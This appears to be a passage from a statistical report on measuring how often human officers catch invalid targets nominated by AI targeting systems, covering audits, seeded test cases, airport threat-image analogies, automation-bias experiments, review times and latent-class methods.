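Even when the condition holds, the correction can be very unstable. Cronin and Vickers changed the number of cancers found among the 40 biopsied patients with normal scans and recalculated. The table compares their results with the same exercise for Operator A, with all 50 rejections verified and 40 approvals sampled.

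| Missed cases found among 40 checked | Corrected catch rate, cancer scan | Corrected catch rate, Operator A |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 57% | 25% |
| 4 | 63% | 30% |
| 3 | 69% | 36% |
| 2 | 77% | 46% |
| 1 | 87% | 63% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% |

For A, each missed target in the sample represents almost 24 in the record. A sample of 40 will contain no invalid targets about 7% of the time, and the auditors would then report that the operator catches every invalid target, even though the operator misses most of them.

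Cronin and Vickers tested the problem on simulated screening data for 5,000 patients, 10% of whom had the disease. They measured the test by the area under the curve, which is the chance that a random sick patient scores higher than a random healthy one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. They verified about 10% of patients, mostly those with high scores, applied the correction, and repeated this 2,000 times. The true value was 0.75, but the middle 95% of the corrected estimates ranged from 0.58 to 0.86. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 77% of the time.

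Verifying more patients did not always help. When the simulation verified 60% of patients but almost none with low scores, it nearly always found no missed cases, and the intervals contained the true value only 67% of the time. When it verified 10% and spread the checks more evenly across the scores, they contained it 93% of the time. The result depended on how many missed cases were found, not on how many patients were verified.

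The same problem has occurred in medical research. A study of a cervical cancer test reported that, after correction, the test caught 100% of cases, but only 122 of the 435 women had received the definitive examination, and none of them was a missed case. Cronin and Vickers calculated that one missed case among them would have reduced the estimate to 70%. The estimate from a heart-disease study with 32 missed cases was much more stable. It was 65%, and would have been 68% with 25 missed cases or 62% with 40.

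About 30 missed cases is therefore a sensible rough target for an audit. Reaching it would take about 475 verified approvals for Operator A. If only 1% of approvals were invalid, it would take 3,000, so an audit needs more verified approvals as operators and machines improve.

The bootstrap, a common way to calculate a margin of error, repeatedly redraws cases from the sample itself. It fails when the sample contains no missed cases, because every redraw contains none either. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* (Broemeling, 2011) instead first assumes that all values are equally likely, then updates that assumption with the observed counts. For Operator A, with no invalid targets among 40 approvals, this gives a 95% interval for the catch rate of about 33% to 99%. The starting assumption strongly affects the result when there is so little data, but the width of the interval at least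 indicates that the sample was too small.

### Cases that nobody can settle

Auditors will be unable to judge some targets, perhaps because the site is inaccessible or the witnesses disagree. They should record these cases as unresolved and calculate the rates twice, once counting all the unresolved cases in the operator's favour and once counting them all against the operator.

Suppose the 190 sampled approvals consist of 10 invalid targets, 142 valid ones and 38 unresolved, while the 50 rejections consist of 36 invalid, 8 valid and 6 unresolved. In the best case for the operator, all the unresolved approvals were valid and all the unresolved rejections were invalid. Scaling the sample up to all approvals, the operator then caught 42 invalid targets and missed about 50, a catch rate of 46%. In the worst case, where the reverse is true, the operator caught 36 and missed about 240, a catch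 rate of 13%. Sampling error widens the range further.

Dropping the unresolved cases gives 40%, which happens to be right here. But it would be wrong if, say, the unresolved strikes were mostly on houses where everyone who could have identified the target had died.

Further investigation would help most on the unresolved approvals. Establishing that 28 of the 38 were valid would raise the worst case from 13% to 26%, while settling all six unresolved rejections would change it by less than two percentage points. The operator does better than chance however these cases are resolved, because d′ is 0.9 in the worst case and 2.3 in the best.

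### Auditors with only the original file

An audit takes much less work if the auditors just reread the file that the operator saw, but they can then find only the errors that the file reveals. Suppose A caught 40 invalid targets and missed 60, and 40 of the missed targets had files that looked the same as those of valid targets. Auditors working from the files would find the other 20 and calculate a catch rate of 40 out of 60, or 67%, when the true rate is 40%. If they share the operator's habits, they will miss some of those 20 too.

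Auditors can estimate both the overall catch rate and the catch rate for detectable errors from a single sample by reviewing each file in two stages. They first record a verdict based only on the file as the operator saw it, then check outside evidence. This order keeps hindsight out of the first verdict. The method requires a stored copy of each file, because a file retrieved later may contain corrections the operator never saw.

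### Proposals for routine audits

Lawyers have proposed automatic audits mainly to make officers more careful. *The Biden Administration Faces a Reckoning Decades in the Making* (Waldman and Paradis, 2022), published on the legal site Lawfare, is about American strikes that skipped the normal targeting process. Troops can call in a strike in self-defence without most of the usual checks, and an Air Force officer told The New York Times that such strikes made up about 80% of sorties against Islamic State by late 2018. One of them, at Baghuz in Syria, reportedly killed dozens of civilians.

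Waldman and Paradis proposed a mandatory, independent review of every strike that bypasses the standard process, with closer scrutiny the more steps the troops skipped. They argued that people take more care when they know somebody will check their work. Routine reviews would also build up data on which allied forces supply reliable information.

Israel's Supreme Court, sitting as the High Court of Justice, set a precedent in 2006 when it ruled on the army's targeted killings. Its judgment, *HCJ 769/02*, requires a thorough and independent investigation of "the precision of the identification of the target" after an attack on a civilian suspected of taking part in hostilities. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Israeli justices uphold military assassinations*, one official said it was not clear how the process was supposed to work, and the right-wing politician Benny Elon complained that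 no nation could win a war if a court decided which targets were acceptable.

Waldman and Paradis accept that procedure can feel like life-threatening red tape to troops under fire. They describe a 2018 battle at Deir al-Zour in Syria, where 40 American special operators relied on air strikes to defeat 500 attackers without losing anyone. A later review would not have delayed those strikes, though the prospect of one might make an officer hesitate. Hesitation would help if it led the officer to examine the evidence more closely, which would raise d′, but the officer might simply reject more nominations of every kind. If auditors look only at strikes, rejecting is the safe choice for the officer's career, and nobody would notice the valid targets the officer rejected.

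The proposal and the Israeli rule both cover only attacks that took place, so they could supply e but not f. The American version would supply e only for strikes that had received the least review.

Scale is another objection. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, the retired Air Force general David Deptula doubts that a targeting system built for counter-insurgency would be useful in a war with a country such as China, where the pace and scale would be very different. He was discussing the Pentagon's civilian-harm plan, but his argument applies even more strongly to fully investigating every strike. It is much weaker against random sampling, since a few hundred cases give about the same precision in a large war as in a small one. But sampling would weaken the deterrent that Waldman and Paradis wanted, because most officers would know that any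 particular decision was unlikely to be checked.

Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) reported that the military ethicist Joseph Chapa, at a congressional hearing in September 2026, urged policymakers to consider whether AI decisions can be audited afterwards. He said that complex systems can make it hard to reconstruct how a recommendation arose. This difficulty matters much less for measuring the operator than for repairing the software. To measure the operator, an auditor has to know whether the target was valid and what was on the operator's screen, but doesn't need to know why the software chose the target.

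Staffing is a more immediate obstacle in the United States, where the Pentagon has cut the offices with the expertise to do this work. Monitoring of new systems is also uncertain. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials on ten military AI projects, and three of them did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system once it was in use.

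Congress has been considering rules that would preserve some of the necessary records. Of the six Senate bills compared in Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026), one by Kirsten Gillibrand would require audit mechanisms and one by Mark Kelly would require records of targeting decisions. If those records included rejections and a copy of each file, they would give auditors the list they need. But the bills offer little guidance on what information the military must keep to reconstruct a decision, and none covers post-strike reviews or investigations where AI contributed to civilian harm.

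Other proposals would collect errors without measuring how common they are. The Senate Armed Services Committee's text for the annual defence bill would create a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The repository would omit failures nobody noticed, and without the total number of decisions it couldn't be used to calculate a failure rate. In the House, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Ansari, 2026) proposed a report to Congress on false positives and false negatives of the AI tools used in strikes on Iran. That report would cover the software's mistakes, not how often officers caught them.

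The House passed its version of the defence bill in July, but the Senate had not brought its own to a floor vote by November, according to the newsletter Banner & Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk*. The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the bill's future uncertain after Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections.

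## Test cases with known answers, and what review times add

Auditors have to work out what was true months after a decision, and for many strikes the evidence no longer exists. An evaluator can avoid this problem by mixing nominations of known status, called seeded test cases, with the ones operators normally see and recording each decision. The catch rate is the share of invalid test cases that the operator rejects, and measuring it requires no site visits and leaves no cases unresolved. How well this rate reflects performance in the field depends on how closely the test cases resemble the errors operators meet there.

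### Test cases in the live queue

The most realistic test cases come from the unit's own past, such as a nomination that an audit found to be invalid, with the names changed. There may be few of these, and operators may remember them. An evaluator can also alter a valid file, for instance by replacing a man's current address with one he left last year, or invent a person. But an operator who looks up an invented person in another database will find nothing, so the most careful operators will realize the case is a test without finding the error planted in it.

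The queue also needs valid test cases, perhaps nominations that several independent sources have confirmed. Otherwise an operator who rejects everything will get a perfect score.

An approved test case must never reach a strike crew. The list of test cases therefore has to be kept outside the operators' software, and the system that passes approved targets to weapons planners has to check every target against the list and stop any match. A second check, run by different staff, would reduce the risk that one mistake kills somebody. The evaluator must also delete the test cases afterwards, because an analyst elsewhere could find an invented militant and nominate real people as targets because of supposed links to him. If the evaluator made a test case by altering a real file, an operator still has to review the original.

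### Fictional threats in X-ray images

Airports have tested their staff this way for more than twenty years. X-ray machines add pre-recorded images of guns, knives and bombs to pictures of real passengers' bags, a practice called threat image projection. A screener who presses the alarm button learns at once whether the threat was fictional and, if so, examines the bag again without it. In *One Year Later*, Schwaninger and Wales trace the idea to the psychologist Donald Broadbent's 1964 discussion of radar monitors and industrial inspection.

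Airports typically add images of threats to the X-rays of 1% to 4% of bags, according to Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*. The European Union requires extra training for screeners who detect too few of these images, and some airports reward or penalise screeners for their scores.

Test images that are too easy can't separate good screeners from weak ones. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, followed 333 screeners of cabin bags for seven months. The screeners detected so many of the standard threats that their scores hardly differed, and the correlation between screeners' scores on odd and even days was only 0.33. Another 74 screeners, who checked hold baggage, worked with a harder set of images. Their correlation was 0.70 after one month and 0.94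 after sixteen.

The hold-baggage system showed pictures of whole bags, half of them harmless, so it could also measure false alarms. The cabin-bag system couldn't, because it recorded real gun finds and false alarms the same way. Cabin screeners' rates of alarm on ordinary bags ranged from 0% to 19%, so two people with the same detection rate could have differed greatly in how well they told dangerous bags from harmless ones. A targeting queue also records correct and mistaken rejections the same way.

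Buser and colleagues later analysed almost 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at one European airport between 2015 and 2019. They estimated reliability, the share of the variation between screeners' scores that reflects real differences rather than luck. Scores reached a reliability of 0.7, which is adequate for comparing groups, after about 100 images per screener. Reaching 0.9, the ideal for decisions about individuals, required between 357 and 728 images within six months, more than most screeners saw. If 3% of a targeting officer's queue were test cases and the officer reviewed 50 files a day, the officer would need 67 working days to see 100 test cases.

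The researchers then compared the scores with the results of nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which auditors tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners whose scores were one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of finding the item. But screeners found only 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for fictional ones, so a score of 90% doesn't mean that a screener finds 90% of real weapons. The evidence comes from a single airport, and an earlier comparison by other researchers found a modest correlation in one data set and none in another.

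Part of the gap may arise because some fictional threats look artificial. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 screeners to rate a sample of 600 images. The screeners judged that 34% had a visible flaw or showed an implausible scene, such as a bomb that seemed to float at an angle among neatly packed clothes or pass through the heel of a shoe. A screener who learns to spot such flaws will score well without getting better at finding weapons. Officers could recognise a test nomination just as easily, perhaps by an unfamiliar analyst's name or a file with unusually little history.

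### What 60 test cases can establish

If a group of operators rejects none of 60 invalid test cases, we can say with 95% confidence that their catch rate on such cases is below about 5%. If the true catch rate is p, the chance of missing all 60 is (1 − p)^60, which falls to 5% when p is 4.9%. The rule of three, a shortcut that divides 3 by the number of cases, also gives 5%. A reviewer like Operator A, who catches 40% of invalid targets, would miss all 60 less than once in a trillion attempts.

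The limit applies to the group's average. If twelve officers reviewed five cases each, the result is weak evidence about any one of them, because an officer with a 45% catch rate would miss all five about one time in 20. The limit also applies only to the kinds of error in the test. A test of sixty stale addresses would not measure how well the group catches mistaken identity.

Estimating the size of a catch rate takes much less work with test cases than with an audit. Measuring A's 40% catch rate to within 10 points either side takes about 92 invalid test cases, whereas auditors would have to investigate 330 approvals.

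An evaluator who has only invalid test cases can still calculate a minimum for d′. Operator A rejects 5% of the ordinary queue. If at most 10% of that queue is invalid, A wrongly rejected at most 5.6% of the valid nominations. With a catch rate of 40%, A's d′ must then be at least 1.3, compared with a true value of 2.0.

With valid test cases as well, the evaluator can turn the identity for the rejection rate around and estimate how many invalid targets the machine is sending:

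invalid share = (rejection rate − wrongful-rejection rate) ÷ (catch rate − wrongful-rejection rate)

For Operator A, the invalid share is (5% − 1.1%) ÷ (40% − 1.1%), or 10%. The operator missed 60% of these invalid targets, or 60 in every 1,000 nominations. This estimate requires no strike investigations, but it relies on A treating the test cases exactly like real ones. If the invalid test cases are too easy and A catches 70% of them, the same formula gives an invalid share of 5.6% and 17 missed targets per 1,000 nominations.

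An evaluator can reduce this error by matching the mix of test cases to the mix of mistakes that audits have found. Suppose the test contains equal numbers of stale addresses, men with the wrong role and men with the wrong identity, and operators catch 80%, 30% and 10% of them, an average of 40%. If real invalid nominations are 10% stale addresses, 50% wrong roles and 40% mistaken identities, the catch rate weighted by those shares is 27%.

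### Simulations and graded answers

A simulation has no weapons to block, so evaluators can use as many invalid cases as they like. They can show the same file to some officers with the machine's score and to others without it, and ask for a judgement before the score appears. They can also ask for a graded answer, which would be awkward in a live queue where officers must answer yes or no.

Suppose an officer rates 100 invalid and 100 valid files on a six-step scale, from "certainly invalid" to "certainly valid". Each of the five boundaries between steps can serve as a threshold, so one session gives five pairs of rates.

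| Files the officer would reject | Catch rate | Wrongful-rejection rate | d′ | d_a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly invalid | 30% | 1% | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| Probably invalid or worse | 45% | 4% | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Possibly invalid or worse | 55% | 10% | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Possibly valid or worse | 65% | 25% | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Probably valid or worse | 80% | 55% | 0.7 | 1.0 |

Plotting the catch rate against the wrongful-rejection rate gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which shows every trade-off this officer could make between missing invalid targets and rejecting valid ones. The area under the curve is about 0.76.

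We can also use the ratings to check whether the equal-variance assumption holds. If the underlying distributions are bell curves, plotting the z-transformed rates gives a straight line whose slope is the ratio s, here about 0.55. As the cut-off loosens, the ordinary d′ falls from 1.8 to 0.7 even though the same officer is reading the same files, while d_a, calculated with the measured s, stays close to 1.

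Real data don't always produce a straight line. In a separate study of X-ray screening, Hofer and Schwaninger found curves that better fitted a model in which the screener is either alerted or not. They recommended reporting d′ alongside A′, a measure that approximates the area under the curve without assuming bell curves.

### Experiments with simulated targets

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, gave 135 people a simulated drone mission with 12 decisions. For each decision, participants saw eight aerial images for 650 milliseconds each, marked with symbols for enemies or civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say which symbol it had carried. A humanoid robot agreed or disagreed at random, which participants did not know. The participant then answered again and chose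 whether to fire a missile.

When the robot disagreed, people changed their identification 58% of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72% to 54%. They changed their decision about whether to fire in 62% of those cases. When it agreed, they stuck with their first answer almost every time. It made no difference whether the robot stood in the room or appeared on a screen. A second experiment varied how human the robot looked, and people again reversed most of their decisions when it disagreed.

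We can roughly reconstruct a catch rate from these averages if we treat each of the robot's opinions as a recommendation to accept or reject. Somebody who ignored the robot would have rejected 72% of its wrong opinions and 28% of its right ones. The participants rejected about 34% of the wrong ones and 9% of the right ones. Their d′ was about 0.9, compared with 1.2 for ignoring the robot, and c moved from zero to about 0.9, a strong lean towards acceptance. This calculation pools everyone's answers and assumes that people's first answers were equally accurate whether the robot then agreed or disagreed, which is likely because its opinions were random. On these figures, deference did more harm through bias than through lost discrimination, because people could still tell better than chance when the robot was wrong but needed much stronger evidence before they rejected its opinion.

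Holbrook and colleagues did not intend the task to model military target identification. The participants could check the robot's opinion only against a fading memory, whereas an officer with a file can look at the evidence again.

Military training may also matter. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. The cadets tried to identify a target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then revise their answer. A 2024 study by Horowitz and Kahn gave the same task to 9,000 adults in nine countries. There, people with the least experience of AI tended slightly to distrust the algorithm, people with a little knowledge tended to trust it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most.

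The cadets were less prone to automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output, than 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Kahn and colleagues suggest that training and familiarity with AI explain the difference, but acknowledge that their study design can't prove it. Fewer than half of the 529 cadets invited completed the survey, spending a median of 12 minutes on it for a bonus worth 0.1% of their course grade.

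People can also make the opposite mistake. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, asked 60 students to play factory inspectors. Each student judged whether a rectangle came from a batch of intact items or a batch of defective ones, which tended to be longer. The researchers set the students' d′ at 1 or 2.3 by changing how much the two batches overlapped. An automatic classifier, whose d′ was also 1 or 2.3, showed a red or green light with every rectangle.

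The students' d′ with the classifier's help was 10% to 15% below what they could have achieved by combining the two sources perfectly. Students with a d′ of 1 who worked with the better classifier reached 2.0, but the classifier alone scored 2.3, so they would have made better decisions by copying its light. Douer and Meyer attribute this to weak judges overestimating their own ability.

The study also measured how much people contributed to each decision, using the share of the variation in their answers that the light did not determine. For the weak students with the better classifier, the best share was 12%, but the actual share was 46%. An officer who often overrules a machine may therefore be adding errors. If a machine is much better than its reviewer, mistakes are fewest when the reviewer contributes almost nothing, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of human control.

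A second experiment, with 30 students, used a classifier that was just as sensitive but flagged items far more readily. Douer and Meyer's model predicts that people should then rely much more on themselves, with the best share of self-reliance rising from 12% to 73%. Across both experiments, the model's predictions correlated strongly with what people did. For targeting, this implies that changing the machine's nomination threshold should change how closely officers check its output, even if the machine's d′ stays the same.

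None of these experiments gave officers realistic intelligence files, and whether people accept a machine's advice depends on the kind of question. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on military ethical dilemmas, participants often doubted that a machine could judge right and wrong, and none of those advised by a robot described following it blindly. People who reject a robot's moral advice may still accept its assessment of whether a man is a fighter.

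### The accuracy figures for Maven

News reports often cite a direct comparison between Maven and human analysts. Military Times reported in March 2026 that Maven identifies objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and that its rate drops below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. The article attributes these figures to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, so they were two years old when the war in Iran began, and the software has changed since.

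They measure whether the software or a person recognised an object in an image, not whether the object was a valid target or whether a person noticed when the software was wrong. For example, an analyst who labelled the Minab school a building would have been marked correct.

It also isn't clear what "correctly" means, so d′ can't be calculated from the percentages alone. If half the images contained the object and neither the software nor the analysts favoured yes or no, accuracies of 60% and 84% would imply d′ values of about 0.5 and 2.0. But if 60% of the images contained tanks, software that always answered "tank" would also score 60%, and its d′ would be zero. If the percentages are the share of objects found, they leave out false alarms.

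The drop to 30% is a reason to be wary of results from good conditions. An experimental Air Force targeting system did worse. In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson told Defense One that it was about 25% accurate in real conditions while reporting 90% confidence, and he blamed its training data. An officer who saw only the confidence figure would have had good reason to approve the system's targets.

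### Why test scores may not hold in combat

Test cases change the behavior they measure. Airports add fictional threats partly so that screeners see prohibited items more often. If 1% of a targeting queue is invalid and an evaluator adds invalid test cases equal to another 3%, operators will see almost four times as many invalid nominations as before. They will probably reject more readily, so the measured catch rate will overstate the rate in a queue without test cases. A laboratory study in which half the cases are invalid would probably overstate it even more.

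Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made significantly more automation bias errors when the machine was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Experiments with mediocre aids might therefore understate how much officers defer to a good one.

Operators usually try harder when they know they are being tested, and the screeners in the airport study knew they were. Feedback can also mislead operators. Buser and colleagues warn that a screener may assume a bag is safe when the machine reports that no fictional threat is present. Similarly, an officer who rejected a nomination and then learned that it wasn't a test might reverse the decision. Giving the feedback at the end of the shift would be safer.

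High stakes can make operators better or worse at catching invalid targets. In Holbrook's simulation, people who had identified a target as an ally were less likely to reverse their answer than those who had identified an enemy, so at least some reluctance to kill persisted in the laboratory. But no commander was waiting for the answer and no soldiers were at risk. Real danger can also lead crews to reject correct information from a machine. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after its crew, under extreme stress, overrode a combat system that had correctly identified the plane as civilian.

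Most of these effects raise operators' scores, so a low score is usually stronger evidence than a high one. If officers who know they are being tested miss 60 easy errors in a row, they are unlikely to do better with harder errors when nobody is watching, unless they didn't take the exercise seriously and just clicked through it. An evaluator would want to compare a high score with a sampled audit before relying on it.

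### Review times

Logs usually record how long a file was open, and an evaluator can use test cases to convert that time into a limit on d′. In a method borrowed from psychology, each officer sees some test files for 20 seconds, some for a minute and some for longer, in random order, and has to answer when the time runs out. The evaluator then calculates d′ for each deadline.

The results commonly follow a curve like this:

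d′(t) = λ × (1 − e^(−(t − δ)/τ)) for times t longer than δ

Here δ is the review time below which the officer can only guess, λ is the best d′ the officer can reach with unlimited time, and τ sets how slowly the officer approaches it. The table uses invented values of 10 seconds for δ, 2.0 for λ and 60 seconds for τ. The last column gives the catch rate if the officer wrongly rejects 5% of valid nominations.

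| Time per file | d′ | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 0.3 | 9% |
| 1 minute | 1.1 | 30% |
| 3 minutes | 1.9 | 59% |
| 10 minutes | 2.0 | 64% |

If experienced officers giving their full attention produced this curve, it would be unreasonable to credit an officer with a d′ much above 0.3 for 20-second reviews, the length that sources reported for Lavender. This inference holds only if the files are of the same kind as those in the test and the recorded time includes all the work. An officer who studied the target in a meeting that morning may need only 20 seconds to confirm it. A file with one glaring error may also take very little time.

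The curve gives only an upper limit, because an officer can leave a file open for ten minutes while on the telephone about something else. Extra time doesn't always help even when people use it. In Benk and Miller's word-puzzle experiment, people who explored the evidence without a recommendation took 48.5 seconds per decision and people who simply received the AI's recommendation took 28.9, but the experiment's groups did not differ significantly in accuracy.

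Average times can also mislead. Officers who spend a minute on every file would catch 30% of invalid targets on the curve above. If they spent 12 seconds on nine files out of ten and just over eight minutes on the tenth, the average would still be a minute, but they would catch only about 12%, assuming they chose the tenth file at random. They would do better if they chose it because it looked wrong. In real logs, longer reviews may even contain more mistakes, since people take longer over difficult cases, which is why the deadlines in the test have to be random.

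Performance also changes over a shift. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for security screening, cites an airport checkpoint study in which detection of fictional threats fell after ten minutes under a high workload. A curve measured with rested officers in a short session would therefore set the limit too high for the eleventh hour of a night shift.

This limit matters because AI-assisted targeting is fast. Katrina Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before the military added large language models and 5,000 afterwards, and that the ability to cross-check them was eroding. According to Kahn and colleagues, an American corps using Maven needed 20 people to match a cell that once needed 2,000. If 20 people had to review all 5,000 targets, working 12 hours each without a break, they would have just under three minutes per target. They could have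 more time, since the military may not send every processed target to a reviewer, or less if several people have to look at each one.

### Interface logs

A more detailed log records which documents, images and maps the officer opened. This is the most direct evidence of whether an officer examined a file, and it can also put an upper limit on the catch rate. Suppose 40 invalid nominations contain detectable errors, 25 of them visible on the summary page and 15 visible only in a satellite image that the officer opens one time in five. The officer could have seen the evidence in about 28 of the 40 cases, so the catch rate for detectable errors can't be much above 70%, apart from a few lucky rejections.

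The log can miss information the officer had, such as an image the officer saw on a colleague's screen instead of opening it, or a telephone call about the school next door. It also doesn't show whether an officer who opened an image looked at the relevant part of it or understood what was there.

Combining logs with test cases fills some of these gaps, because the evaluator knows where the error is in each test case. If an officer approves an invalid test case without opening the image that contradicts it, the officer has relied on the machine without checking. An officer who opens the image and still approves either misunderstood the evidence or trusted the machine over it. The first officer needs more time or a rule that requires opening the image. Those changes would do little for the second, who needs training or a reason to believe that the machine can be wrong.

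Comparing catch rates between files where the officer opened the image and files where the officer didn't will usually exaggerate the value of opening it, because officers tend to look further when something already seems wrong. Making the image open automatically in a random half of the test cases and comparing the two halves gives a better estimate.

Neither kind of log records whether the target was valid, so neither can produce a d′ without test cases or an audit. Officers will also adapt once they learn that somebody counts the images they open, and some will open every image without reading any. Recording how long each image stays on screen would expose officers who close images immediately, but not those who wait a few seconds first.

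## Estimates from comparing reviewers when no truth is available

Audits and test cases both require somebody to establish whether nominations are valid. An evaluator can avoid some of that work by comparing reviewers. One method has several people judge the same nominations and uses only their answers. Another gives operators different nominations drawn at random from one queue and combines their approval rates with post-strike assessments. Both methods rely on assumptions that a targeting unit can easily violate.

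### Two reviewers and two districts

Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed how to estimate the error rates of two medical tests when nobody knows which patients are ill. Doctors give both tests to everyone in two populations with different disease rates. In targeting, two reviewers would judge the same nominations from two districts with different shares of invalid targets, without seeing each other's answers.

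Call the reviewers X and Y. In a district with invalid share s, where C is a reviewer's catch rate and W the wrongful-rejection rate:

share both reject = s × C_X × C_Y + (1 − s) × W_X × W_Y

Multiplying the rates assumes conditional independence, meaning that once we know whether a nomination is valid, X's answer doesn't help predict Y's. Similar equations give the shares that only X rejects, only Y rejects and neither rejects. The four shares add up to 100%, so each district supplies three independent numbers. If each reviewer's catch rate and wrongful-rejection rate are the same in both districts, there are six numbers for six unknowns: these four rates and the invalid share in each district.

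The table shows an invented example with 1,000 nominations from each district.

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Both reject | 33 | 79 |
| Only X rejects | 97 | 111 |
| Only Y rejects | 117 | 171 |
| Both approve | 753 | 639 |

The solution starts from how often both reviewers reject the same nomination. In the north, X rejects 13% of nominations and Y rejects 15%. If their answers were unrelated, both would reject 1.95% of nominations, but they both reject 3.3%, an excess of 1.35 percentage points. In the south the excess is 3.15 points. In the model, the excess comes from the invalid nominations, which both reviewers are more likely to reject. It equals s × (1 − s), where s is the share of nominations that are invalid, multiplied by each reviewer's catch rate minus their wrongful-rejection rate.

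Between north and south, X's rejection rate rises by 6 points and Y's by 10. Each rise equals the reviewer's gap multiplied by the difference between the two invalid shares. Dividing each district's excess by the product of the two rises (0.06 × 0.10) cancels the gaps and leaves two equations in the invalid shares:

s_north × (1 − s_north) ÷ (s_south − s_north)² = 2.25

s_south × (1 − s_south) ÷ (s_south − s_north)² = 5.25

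Shares of 10% and 30% satisfy both. X's gap is then 6 ÷ 0.20, or 30 points, and Y's is 50. In the north, X's 13% rejection rate equals its wrongful-rejection rate plus a tenth of its gap, which is 3 points. X therefore wrongly rejects 10% of valid nominations and catches 40% of invalid ones. Y also wrongly rejects 10% of valid nominations, but catches 60% of invalid ones.

Shares of 90% and 70% also satisfy the equations, with X rejecting 10% of invalid nominations and 40% of valid ones. Hui and Walter rule out this solution by assuming that the established test has some practical value. Here the evaluator would have to assume that reviewers do better than chance, which is part of what critics of rubber-stamping dispute.

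The method also breaks down for the reviewer critics most have in mind. If Y approves everything, X and Y never reject the same nomination, Y's rejection rate is the same in every district, and X's catch rate could be almost anything. If Y rejects 5% at random, as Operator B does, Y's rejection rate stays flat between districts while X's rises, so the evaluator can at least conclude that Y is working at chance, but X's catch rate remains unknown.

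With 1,000 nominations per district, the 95% interval for X's catch rate runs from about 26% to 54%. The interval widens as the invalid shares get closer together, and if they are equal there is no solution. Rates close to zero also make estimation harder. Rydevik, Innocent and McKendrick (2018), in *Evaluating Diagnostic Tests With Near-Perfect Specificity*, simulated trials of a cattle tuberculosis test that almost never gives a false positive, using 10,000 to 100,000 animals, and found that useful precision requires very large samples. They recommend verifying a small group first and using the result in the analysis of the larger one. A targeting unit could do the same with a small audit and a larger set of nominations that two people have reviewed.

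Hui and Walter tried their method on two skin tests for tuberculosis, using 555 people in an American school district and 1,322 at a Missouri sanatorium. They estimated that the tests missed 3.4% and 3.1% of cases. Among 362 sanatorium patients whose disease a laboratory culture had confirmed, the tests missed 3.0% and 3.3%. The figures agree closely, but the check didn't cover false positives, and the patients came from the same sanatorium study.

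### Three or more reviewers

A third reviewer removes the need for a second district. Three yes/no answers can combine in eight ways, which gives seven independent proportions for seven unknowns: three catch rates, three wrongful-rejection rates and one invalid share. Such models are called latent-class models because they sort cases into hidden classes.

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed a general procedure for estimating error rates from patient records on which several observers disagree. Applied to targeting, it starts with a rough guess at which nominations are invalid, such as the majority vote. The evaluator uses that guess to estimate each reviewer's error rate, then recalculates the probability that each nomination is invalid, giving more weight to reviewers with lower error rates. The evaluator repeats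 these two steps until the estimates settle. The procedure also works when there are more than two possible answers.

These methods can work. *Latent class modeling to compare testing platforms for detection of antibodies* (Wiegand, Cooley and colleagues, 2018) compared three blood tests for past chlamydia infection. The best-fitting models gave detection rates within seven percentage points of those from an earlier comparison with a reference test. The estimates were less precise, with one test's interval running from 73% to 100%, compared with 88% to 98% using the reference. No model with only positive and negative results fitted well, and adding an "indeterminate" category helped. Targeting reviewers could likewise mark files as unsure.

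### When reviewers make the same mistakes

Hui and Walter thought it reasonable to assume that tests with "unrelated bases", such as an X-ray and a blood test, make errors independently. But two targeting officers normally read the same file and see the same machine score. If the file is misleading, it will probably mislead both of them, and the calculation will count their agreement as accuracy.

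In the two-district example, suppose that for every invalid nomination with an error X and Y could see, there was another whose file looked just like a valid one. X and Y would reject those at the same 10% rate as valid nominations, so every count in the table would stay the same. But the true invalid shares would be 20% and 60%, and the true catch rates would be 25% instead of 40% for X and 35% instead of 60% for Y. The calculation finds the catch rate only for detectable errors, and the reviewers' answers can't reveal the others.

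A shared machine score can cause a much larger error. Suppose two officers ignore the evidence and reject 90% of nominations with a low score and 2% of the rest. Low scores make up 5% of the northern queue and 15% of the southern one. The calculation will estimate that both officers catch 90% of invalid targets and wrongly reject 2% of valid ones, a d′ of 3.3. If the score is unrelated to validity, each officer actually rejects about 6% of northern nominations and 15% of southern ones, whether valid or invalid, so their d′ within each district is zero.

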